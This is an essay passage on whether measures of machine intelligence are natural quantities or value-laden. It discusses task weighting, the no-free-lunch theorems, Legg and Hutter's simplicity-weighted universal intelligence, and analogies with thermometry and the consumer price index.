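# Is machine intelligence a natural quantity or a value-laden concept?

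## Why a measure of intelligence needs a task weighting

A measure of machine intelligence sums up how well an artificial system performs across many tasks, usually as a single number that lets people compare systems and follow progress. The tasks may be exam questions, games, programming jobs or anything else a system can do well or badly. Few systems are best at everything, so the number depends on the task weighting, the rule that sets how much each task counts in the score. Whoever builds the measure has to choose a weighting, even if only by taking a plain average.

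Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a rule can be more than a convenience. Some treat intelligence as a natural quantity, one whose scale depends on how things are and not on the interests or notation of whoever measures it. If they are right, there is a correct weighting to find. Others hold that the word "intelligence" carries a value judgement, much as "health" does, and that the weights should express what people care about. The weights could also be just a convention.

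Take three systems and three tasks, each marked from 0 to 1.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

A plain average puts B ahead of A, while giving half the weight to task 1 puts A ahead of B. Neither ranking involves an error in marking or arithmetic. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, A's lead over B is 0.5w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.5w₃. A therefore ranks higher whenever w₁ exceeds w₃ by more than a fifth of w₂, and the six scores do not determine whether it does.

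A and B both beat C on every task, so they beat it under every weighting, given that weights are never negative. This relation is called dominance, and where it holds, we can say that one machine is more intelligent than another without settling the weights. The weights still affect the size of the gap. C trails A by 0.1 if task 2 or task 3 carries all the weight, and by 0.6 if task 1 does. A single task on which the weaker system wins breaks dominance, and a longer list of tasks is more likely to contain one. Each of the two systems then ranks above the other under some weighting, such as one that puts all the weight on a task where it leads.

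Another option is not to combine the results from different tasks into a single score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that David Wechsler, whose tests became the standard for measuring human intelligence, wanted a profile of results in separate areas alongside the overall IQ. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt go further for concepts such as poverty and social exclusion, which they think have too many sides for any single metric to capture without loss of meaning (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*). Perhaps intelligence is like that. But without a single score, the question "which is more intelligent, A or B?" has no answer, and anyone who wants one has to choose weights.

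### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formal theory, an agent is the system that gets the score. An environment is a task together with its reward, so it includes whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, and the fallen coins are what it observes. The reward is both coins, worth a dollar, for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best plan is always to guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. With biased coins, a better agent would keep count of the results and change its guess.

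What makes an agent the agent it is, for the purposes of the theory, is its policy, written π: the rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action, or to probabilities for its next action. An environment, written μ, maps the same history to probabilities for the next observation and reward. Let the two interact and the rewards have an expected total, V(π, μ), which serves as the agent's result on that task. An overall score then has the form

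score(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments in the measure and w(μ) is the weight of each. When the weights sum to one, w is also called a task distribution, and the score is the result to expect on a task drawn at random with those probabilities. A task that the measure leaves out has weight zero, so choosing the tasks is already part of choosing the weights.

A weighting problem arises even within a single environment. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are about 900 and 936. Which agent did better depends on how much early reward counts against late reward. The standard approach is to apply a discount rate, which shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per round,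 but Legg and Hutter point out that this leaves the question open, because the rate is a free parameter. They prefer to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The preference between early and late reward is then part of each environment's definition, so the measurer no longer has to set it separately.

The choice of weights is harder to hide when intelligence is measured across environments. Legg and Hutter want to include every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many. They can't all have equal weight, because any positive weight added infinitely many times gives an infinite total, and a weight of zero gives a total of zero. "Mathematically, we must weight some environments higher than others," they write. "But how?" Their answer is to give simpler environments more weight.

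### Three answers

That proposal illustrates the natural answer to which weighting is right, which is that nature or mathematics singles one out. Legg and Hutter want a definition of intelligence to be objective, to rest on principles unlikely to change with time, and to cover humans, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. If some weighting meets that standard, a person who prefers another is mistaken, as a person relying on a faulty thermometer would be.

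The evaluative answer starts from the concept of intelligence rather than from the mathematics. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes a thing and judges it. Health is an example, since calling people healthy reports facts about their bodies and minds and also says that they are in a good state. The World Health Organization defines health as a state of "complete physical, mental, and social well-being". Two doctors could agree on every measurement of a patient with a ruined knee and another with mild depression, yet disagree about which patient is healthier because they differ over how much each condition matters. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that intelligence is also a thick concept, a term of praise that purports to describe people's abilities. They find value judgements in both human IQ tests and machine learning benchmarks, starting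 with the decision about which tasks matter enough to include.

If they are right, the concept of intelligence requires weights that express what people care about, so such weights are not a defect in the measure. A weighting could still be mistaken in a different way, by neglecting something that matters or by serving one group's interests while being taken to serve everyone's.

The weighting could also be conventional, meaning that people adopt it because it is convenient or because they have agreed on it, without claiming that it is the right one. Its defenders can criticize a rival weighting only for being awkward or for departing from what everyone else uses. Conventionalism about measurement has a respectable history in physics. Ernst Mach held that there is no fact of the matter about which liquid expands most evenly as it warms, because equal steps of temperature have no definite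 meaning until someone picks a standard liquid. Henri Poincaré said much the same about equal stretches of time. He thought that what scientists treat as a discovery about duration was an unconscious preference for simple descriptions.

### Temperature

Temperature, Mach's example, is a quantity whose early measurements disagreed and later improved. Early thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers marked the scales there, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the subject. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature would require already knowing the temperature.

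Experimenters tried to avoid this circularity. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the temperature the mixture should have, and compared thermometers against the result. Where the calculation gave 40, on a scale with boiling water at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water takes in the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which John Dalton, among others, denied. In the 1840s Victor Regnault dropped the theory and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. At 350 degrees on the air thermometer, two made with different glass read 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 of a degree.

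That was a much better instrument, but its scale was still not a natural one. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the air-thermometer scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), since it depended on one particular substance. He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine can draw from a given quantity of heat, as the heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, depends only on the two temperatures, and not on whether steam or air drives the engine. Thomson therefore proposed to define degrees by work, so that a unit of heat descending through any one degree would yield the same amount. In 1854 he adopted a different definition, also independent of any particular substance, which still underlies the most exact thermometry. It sets the ratio of two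 temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat that it gives out at the other.

### A basket of goods

The consumer price index is a useful contrast because it is openly a weighted sum. Statisticians average the price changes of many goods, weighting each by how much households spend on it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026), which covers US prices up to December 2025, shelter has a weight of 35.5%, food 13.7% and energy 6.3%. Over the year, electricity rose by 6.7% and petrol fell by 3.4%, so a household's inflation depended a good deal on whether it bought petrol.

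These weights can be checked against data and corrected. The bureau takes them from surveys of what people buy, so a statistician who gave shelter 5% would be wrong about American households. Since January 2023 the bureau has updated the weights every year, using spending data from two years before. Frequent updates matter because people switch away from goods whose prices rise fastest, so old weights generally overstate inflation, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* explains. The National Academies' *Modernizing the Consumer Price Index for the 21st Century* (2022) says the weights must represent current reality as far as possible.

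Yet someone has to decide which households to count. The main index covers city dwellers, over 90% of the population, and leaves out farming families, soldiers and prisoners, among others. A second index follows urban wage earners and clerical workers, and a third, experimental one follows people aged 62 and over. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental CPI for Americans 62 years of age and older*, prices rose between December 1982 and December 2007 by 115.2% on the main index, 110.0% on the wage earners' index and 126.5% on the index for older people, who spend a larger share of their money on medical care and housing. More surveying could not show that one of these is the true rise in prices, because each is correct for its population. The choice of population depends on what the figure is for.

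### What would make a weighting natural

Philosophers who are realists about measurement have tried to say what temperature has that the price index lacks. They hold that some measurable properties exist independently of anyone's conventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their main arguments. Those arguments lead fairly directly to three tests for a natural quantity: whether it is independent of the describer's choices, whether independent methods of measuring it agree, and whether it helps explain other facts.

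An independent measure can still involve some choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both conventions, and a simple formula converts one to the other. Thomson's two scales differ more deeply, since absolute zero is infinitely far down on the 1848 scale and at zero on the 1854 one, though neither scale depends on any substance. None of these choices changes which of two bodies is hotter. Even thermometers whose readings disagreed mostly put bodies in the same order (water near freezing is an exception, because it shrinks as it warms). Changing the task weights, however, reverses the order of A and B, which is a worse problem than the disagreement between mercury and alcohol. A natural weighting would at least have to settle the order without depending on anything the measurer could have chosen differently. The price index fails this test, though only where someone has to pick the population.

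Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. Before the kelvin could be redefined in terms of the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, an international committee required support for the constant's value from at least two fundamentally different methods of measurement, because a single method might hide an error. *The Boltzmann project* (Fischer, Fellmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports that three methods supported the value. One used the speed of sound in a gas, another a gas's dielectric constant (its response to an electric field), and the third the electrical noise in a resistor. A fourth, based on the spectral lines of a gas, confirmed the result less precisely. The remaining uncertainty was a ten-thousandth of a degree at the temperature where ice, water and vapour coexist. For intelligence, the equivalent would be two lines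 of reasoning that start from unrelated assumptions and arrive at task weightings that rank systems alike. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if it came from a shared premise.

A quantity can pass both of these tests without explaining anything. An example is an object's mass multiplied by its age, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests and which any competent laboratory can confirm. Temperature does explain things. In a gas it is proportional to the average energy of the moving particles, which is why pressure and the speed of sound vary with it. Einstein used the same theory in 1905 to explain the jitter of tiny grains suspended in water, and Jean Perrin's measurements of that jitter soon yielded a value for the Boltzmann constant that was off by only about 1%. A price index also explains some things. Because its weights match what pensioners buy, the index for older people would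 help explain why a pension tied to general prices buys a little less each year. A quantity can therefore pass this test of explanation to a greater or lesser degree. A machine's weighted score would pass it to the extent that the score explained something that the separate results, or the same results under other weights, did not.

The history of thermometry is also a reason not to apply the tests too strictly. In 1800 temperature would have failed the test of independence, and a sceptic could have cited the disagreement between mercury, alcohol and water thermometers as proof that its scale was a matter of taste. Chang describes how, over repeated rounds, better instruments then led to a more precise concept of temperature, which led to still better instruments. An arbitrary element in today's best proposal for weighting tasks therefore counts against the proposal, but is a reason to reject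 it only if someone can show that no refinement would remove that element.

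## Why counting all tasks equally is not a neutral choice

A measure that weights every possible task of a given kind equally gives every system the same score, whether or not it learns anything. This is true even if someone chooses equal weighting because they distrust every argument for giving one task more weight than another and want nobody's interests to affect the score. The no-free-lunch theorems establish this result, and are so named because a method's failure on some problems offsets its success on others.

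### Eight functions

The smallest useful case has three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A function assigns a label to each input, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. A predictor uses the labels of the first two inputs to predict the third. If the first two labels agree, a predictor called the follower predicts the same label again. If they differ, there is no pattern to continue, so let the follower predict 0. A second predictor, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite of the follower.

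| Labels of the three inputs | Follower's guess | Contrarian's guess | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Follower |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Follower |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Follower |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Follower |

Suppose each of three inputs has one of two possible labels, which gives eight possible functions. A predictor sees the labels of the first two inputs and guesses the label of the third. Two functions fit the labels it has seen, and they disagree only about the third input, so any guess is right on one and wrong on the other. Every predictor is therefore right on exactly four of the eight functions.

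Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, apply the same count to someone who guesses every morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing each day from the days before it. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and none right in one. The rules therefore have the same distribution of results as well as the same average.

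Larger cases work the same way. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and they divide evenly among the k possible labels of any unseen input. Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. Input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and for each of the 19 possible labels, about 15 quintillion of them give input 0 that label. Most people would guess that input 0 has label 0, but one of the functions that fit is a cubic formula that gives it label 9.

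### What the theorems average over

The general result came first for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples and then labels new ones. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured error only on inputs outside the examples, because a program could memorise the others. On that measure, loosely speaking, method A beats method B on as many target functions as B beats A. Practitioners often choose between learning programs by cross-validation, holding back some of the data and keeping the program that predicts it best. Averaged over all targets, this does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the program that predicts the held-back data worst.

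Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search, in which a program looks for the highest or lowest value of a function. The program examines one point at a time and can use the values it has found to choose the next point. Suppose the eight functions above give the heights of three points, and the aim is to find a height of 1. The first point examined has height 1 in four of the functions, and the second has height 1 in two of the remaining four. Every program therefore succeeds within two steps on six of the eight functions, whatever order it uses. The theorem covers any finite number of points and heights, and any measure of performance based on the values found. It does not count computing time or repeat visits to a point. Averaged over all functions, a program that moves towards higher values finds high values no sooner than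 one that moves towards lower values.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses both results with a formula of the same form as the score in the previous section, where each function is weighted by the probability of meeting it. A method does well to the extent that it succeeds on the more probable functions. If all functions are equally probable, the sum is the same for every method.

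So no method can dominate another over the full set of functions, because the dominant method would then have a higher average. In the previous section, systems A and B could dominate C, and a plain average could separate A from B, only because the measure left out every other possible task. The theorems don't apply to ordinary benchmarks for the same reason.

The exact tie also depends on how the measurer scores the answers. If the possible labels are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer, a predictor that always guesses 1 has an average penalty of 2/3, while one that always guesses 0 has 5/3. Equal weighting then ranks the first predictor above the second, even though the first has learned nothing from the data.

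Equal weighting therefore amounts to the strong assumption that what a system has seen never bears on what it will see next. In a 1995 reply that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Rao and colleagues described this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Almost everyone who uses the word "intelligence" thinks it includes learning from experience, which earns a system no credit under equal weighting.

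Wolpert has objected to reading the theorems as a description of the real world. The theorems use the equal distribution to compare methods, and he writes that "in no sense should they be interpreted as advocating such a distribution". When William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the theorems to argue against evolution, Wolpert said that Dembski had misapplied them and called the treatment "written in jello", according to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian also complain of widespread misunderstanding, but they criticize researchers who publish results without explaining how they got round the theorems.

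Wolpert also rejects the opposite mistake of dismissing the theorems because real problems are obviously not all equally likely. The fact that they aren't does not tell anyone which method to prefer, and some unequal weightings even leave the tie in place. Suppose only the three functions with a single 1 have any weight, and each has the same weight. A search program then finds the 1 at the first look in one case out of three, wherever it starts.

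In the 1996 paper, Wolpert went further and gave equal weighting a special status because the methods tie again if we average over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer, it seems rightly, that counting all the weightings equally also needs to be justified. They also object to Wolpert's view that anyone who prefers a method must first show that the real distribution favours it. In their view, Wolpert must justify the equal distribution and has not done so. This dispute over the burden of proof hardly matters for a measure of intelligence, because anyone who publishes an overall score has used some weighting and can fairly be asked to defend it.

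Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model of evolution to test whether experience could supply the weights. Each creature in a large population computes one fixed function on the 19 inputs, and survives each day only if it answers that day's input correctly. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those correctly. If the original population was an even sample of all functions, one survivor in 19 answers a new input correctly on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection helps only if the starting population already favours some functions. The same calculation applies to a researcher who has seen many whole tasks and wants to predict the next one. Experience can still refine a weighting that starts out unequal. Surveys of the tasks that people or machines actually meet could also set the weights, as household surveys do for the price index,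 but someone would have to decide whose tasks to survey.

### Infinite sets and regrouped tasks

The theorems are about finite sets, a restriction Wolpert and Macready defend on the grounds that a digital computer represents each number with a fixed number of bits. But Legg and Hutter use infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weight. If we instead put the tasks in a list, weight the first N equally, and let N grow, the result depends on the order of the list. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If the list has two odd numbers for each even one, every whole number still appears exactly once, but in the long run only a third of the entries are even. A system that succeeded only on the even-numbered tasks would score 1/2 on the first list and 1/3 on the second.

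Infinite sequences of 0s and 1s can be weighted equally, in a sense, by treating each entry as the toss of a fair coin. But Gerhard Schurz, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, points out that this gives all the sequences a computer could generate a total weight of zero. Hernández-Orallo (2019) concludes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that no uniform distribution is possible if tasks are programs, and turns to the family of weightings that favour short programs, which includes the simplicity weighting.

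Even with a finite set of tasks, we can't weight them equally until we decide what counts as one task. If we sort the eight functions into two groups, the constant ones (000 and 111) and the six that vary, and give each group half the weight, each constant function has a weight of 1/4 and each of the others 1/12. This equal weighting of groups rewards continuing patterns. The follower is right on both constant functions and two of the others, so its score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the contrarian's falls to 1/3.

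Which functions are constant depends on the notation, even though constant functions may seem a natural group. Suppose a second observer records the third label with the symbols 0 and 1 swapped. What the first observer writes as 001 and 110, the second writes as 000 and 111. If the second observer gives half the weight to functions that look constant in the new notation, the contrarian gets 2/3 and the follower 1/3. Both observers have weighted two groups equally, yet they disagree about which predictor is better. The first notation is more convenient, but equal weighting was supposed to avoid relying on convenience.

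The same thing happens with ordinary benchmarks. In the previous section's table, equal weights put B ahead of A. If the benchmark's builders split task 1 into two halves, and each system does as well on both halves as it did on the whole, equal weights on the resulting four tasks put A ahead by about 0.63 to 0.53, even though neither system has changed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that, for reasons like these, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up on the uniform distribution as an objective expression of ignorance.

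### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the no-free-lunch theorems came up in a public argument about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves because they consider only problems they can think of, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025). He gave chess as an example of human limits, since people lack the memory to search far through the possible moves.

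Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program), so their architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it remarkable that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

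LeCun is right that a list of tasks drawn up by people will favour people. That is a good reason to distrust the list, but it does not show that human abilities are narrow, because the problems left off the list count against people only if we give those problems some weight. Losing at chess to a specialised program does not show narrowness either. Hernández-Orallo describes a sense of generality in which a general system could be second-best at everything, and such a system would lose to a specialist at every task.

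Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a different weakness. An old laptop with unlimited extra memory could also run any program, given enough time. All systems that can do this are equally universal, so universality can't be used to rank them by intelligence. They differ in how much time, memory and data they need for each task, and anyone who wants to combine those differences into a single score has to decide how much each task counts.

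Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to learn any pattern. For any predictor that runs on a computer, one can write a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every entry wrong, however much time and data it has. A person could perhaps still learn that sequence by being told the rule, which may be closer to what Hassabis had in mind, but the teacher would already have done the hard part of finding the rule.

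### "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"

LeCun and three co-authors developed the case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The arithmetic is correct. If yes-or-no questions are written in five characters of eight bits each, there are 2⁴⁰ possible questions, about 1.1 trillion, and 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion ways to answer them all. Storing an arbitrary set of answers takes 137 gigabytes. A machine with half that memory can represent at most one set in 2 to the power of 550 billion. Below that size, doubling or halving the memory hardly changes the verdict, because every such machine covers a tiny fraction of the sets. Almost all the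 sets it misses are patternless tables of answers, which a system could only memorise. Missing them is a serious failing only if each table counts for as much as arithmetic or French, which again assumes that all tasks should be weighted equally.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a truly general system is not feasible. They restate it in terms of energy: a system that spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a different argument from the theorem, which holds however much energy or computing power a system has. The energy argument also assumes that tasks don't share resources. But a single procedure for multiplication handles infinitely many multiplication problems without further learning, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when they have a common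 structure. The theorem does rule out a method that is better than every other method on every problem, but a method could still be better on average if problems with some pattern to them are given more weight.

The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the field's goal instead of general intelligence. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. The abstract limits the human tasks to "anything important that we can do". The paper measures progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

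"Important" and "useful" act as a task weighting here. The SAI paper adds the condition of utility to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. It does not define utility, but it mentions economic value and agreement across society as candidates and says the choice is largely beside the point of its argument. That may be true of the argument against general intelligence, but the choice matters a great deal for a measure of SAI. Suppose one system learns to fold proteins in a day and laundry in ten days, while another learns to fold laundry in a day and proteins in ten. A pharmaceutical company and a household would disagree about which system adapts faster overall, and the learning times alone cannot settle the disagreement.

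## Weighting environments by their simplicity

Equal weighting leaves all learners tied because it counts a patternless table of answers as much as a regular one. Legg and Hutter break the tie by giving each environment a weight that depends on the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their measure, universal intelligence, is the most fully worked-out attempt to derive a task weighting from mathematics alone.

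### From a definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, distilled from many by psychologists and AI researchers: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then express each part of that sentence mathematically.

Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent a goal, because a tester can't assume that a machine understands language. Animal trainers have the same problem with dogs and use food as the reward. Legg and Hutter use a number between 0 and 1 in each round. In one of their examples, the agent can only choose up or down, and it receives a reward of 2^-k in round k if its choice differs from the previous one. The available reward halves each round, so the total stays within the cap of 1. Because of that cap, V(π, μ) always lies between 0 and 1.

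Legg and Hutter admit only environments that a computer could simulate. Without that limit there would be more environments than finite descriptions, and nobody could test an agent in an environment that has no description. The environments can still involve chance, since a short program can specify a fair coin even though no program could list a typical endless series of its tosses. They think the limit is a mild restriction, because a computer could simulate every law of standard physics.

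To choose the weights, Legg and Hutter consider an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Many hypotheses fit whatever the agent has seen, just as many functions fitted the three labelled inputs in the previous section. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Legg and Hutter take this rule as given and want agents to benefit on average from following it, so simple environments must weigh more than complex ones. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it has an elaborate structure but gives full reward whatever the agent does.

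Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. In *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, Li and Vitányi (1990) describe a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones in about 55 bits, by giving the number in binary and the digit to repeat. A short program can also generate the endless digits of π, but a long series of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The exact number of bits depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language.

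Legg and Hutter use a language in which no program is the beginning of another. Suppose someone writes a program in it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, and no two programs can come up in the same series of tosses, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. Giving each environment the weight 2^-K therefore keeps the total finite, which equal weights could not do. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

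Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with capped rewards. An environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Earning an extra 0.001 in the 10-bit environment adds more to an agent's score than going from nothing to full marks in the 20-bit one.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because finding K requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

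### Which agents score high

The formula still allows some comparisons. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random lowest, at least among agents that aren't trying to fail. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also scores very low. It earns a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little elsewhere because it only plays chess. If 100 bits were enough to specify chess and an opponent, which is surely too few, perfect play would add less than 10^-30 to the score.

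The same arithmetic applies to tasks that people value more than chess, such as medicine and French. These would take far more bits to specify than chess, so mastering either would add almost nothing to a system's score. The system would score high only if the ability that let it learn the task also worked in a great many other environments.

Legg and Hutter's simplest learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. They rank it above Deep Blue because even trivial environments contain regularities that it can learn and Deep Blue can't. It fails at the up-and-down game, which requires an agent to remember its own last move, but a learner with a longer memory succeeds. Both do badly in a playground where an agent gets a small reward each round for resting at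 the bottom of a slide. Climbing gives no reward, but it leads to a ride down that gives 16 times as much as resting would in the same round. Always climbing yields more than five times as much reward as always resting, but an agent has no reason to start climbing unless it looks two rounds ahead.

Legg and Hutter expect each of these improvements to raise Υ, which is plausible, though they don't prove it for every case. A bigger table takes longer to fill, and because the total reward is capped, the amount left to earn shrinks towards zero as the rounds pass, so a slow learner can lose more at the start than it makes up later. They acknowledge that more complex agents are usually hard to rank. They are also unsure how well people would score, since human brains are specialised for human senses, and people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

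AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by giving every computable environment a weight of 2^-K, according to how strongly it believes in that environment. After each round, it shifts weight towards the environments that best predicted what happened, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need to know K. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that it approaches optimal performance in every environment where a general agent could.

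However, AIXI's top ranking is not independent evidence for the weighting. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Any other weighting would also have its own top-scoring agent, one that starts with those weights as its beliefs and plans accordingly.

### How far the measure is objective

Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria", and they say it is in no way anthropocentric. They argue that ordinary intelligence tests reflect the culture, values and theories of the people who choose the questions and weight the answers. Computation seems less dependent on such choices, because every model of it proposed so far can compute the same things. They believe that weighting all computable environments by their Kolmogorov complexity avoids defining intelligence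 relative to any culture or species.

"We have not entirely removed the problem," they acknowledged, because changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but had no satisfactory way to choose the right machine.

The formula also contains a choice about goals, which they discuss less. Each environment includes its own reward, so 2^-K weights goals as well as worlds. Roughly, an environment's complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the world plus the number needed to specify what is rewarded in it. In a simulated kitchen, a rule that rewards the agent whenever an object moves is short, while a rule that rewards it for a meal the guests enjoy needs some description of human taste. If the second rule took only 60 more bits, moving objects would get about a billion billion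 times as much weight as cooking.

Occam's razor doesn't obviously support that. It is advice about what to believe, and someone can accept that simple worlds are more probable without accepting that simple goals matter more. Legg and Hutter could answer that the agent doesn't know its goal and has to form hypotheses about it from the rewards, as it does about the rest of its environment. That fairly describes the agent's position, but a simple rule is a better guess only if whoever sets the rewards tends to choose rules with short programs. Dog trainers and employers, for example, show no sign of doing so.

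In their replies to critics, Legg and Hutter accept that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world. They say a more accurate framework would separate the goal system from the agent and the environment, but they include it in the environment because that is enough for their purposes. If the goal system were separate, one could weight worlds by simplicity and goals by some other measure, which one would have to specify.

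Weighting by simplicity also gives nearly equal weight to a goal and its opposite, since reversing a reward rule takes only a few extra bits. An agent with a built-in tendency to keep things intact would lose much of what it gained in other environments when placed in those that reward breakage. To score high, an agent must have no strong leanings and take its goals from the rewards. That may be good in a general-purpose tool, but it is a particular idea of intelligence, and it enters the measure through the weighting.

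### Whether complex environments count

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the measure is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but Alexander thinks an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100 bits. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had made a similar complaint in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They estimated that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about 95% of the weight, and worried that a genius who was bad at simple things would score badly.

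Almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, because there are infinitely many environments and only finitely many programs of 100 bits or fewer. But the claim about the score doesn't follow from the halving of the weights, because the number of environments grows almost as fast as each one's weight shrinks.

Some environments reward the agent for spelling out a fixed string of n bits. For each n there are 2ⁿ of them, one for each string. A program can specify any one of them by stating n, listing the string bit by bit, and adding a fixed amount of code for the rules. Stating n takes K(n) bits and listing the string takes n, so each environment's complexity is at most n + K(n) plus a constant, and its weight is at least 2^-(n + K(n)), up to a constant factor. Together, the 2ⁿ environments therefore weigh at least 2^-K(n), up to the same factor, a bound that depends only on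 the number of bits needed to state n.

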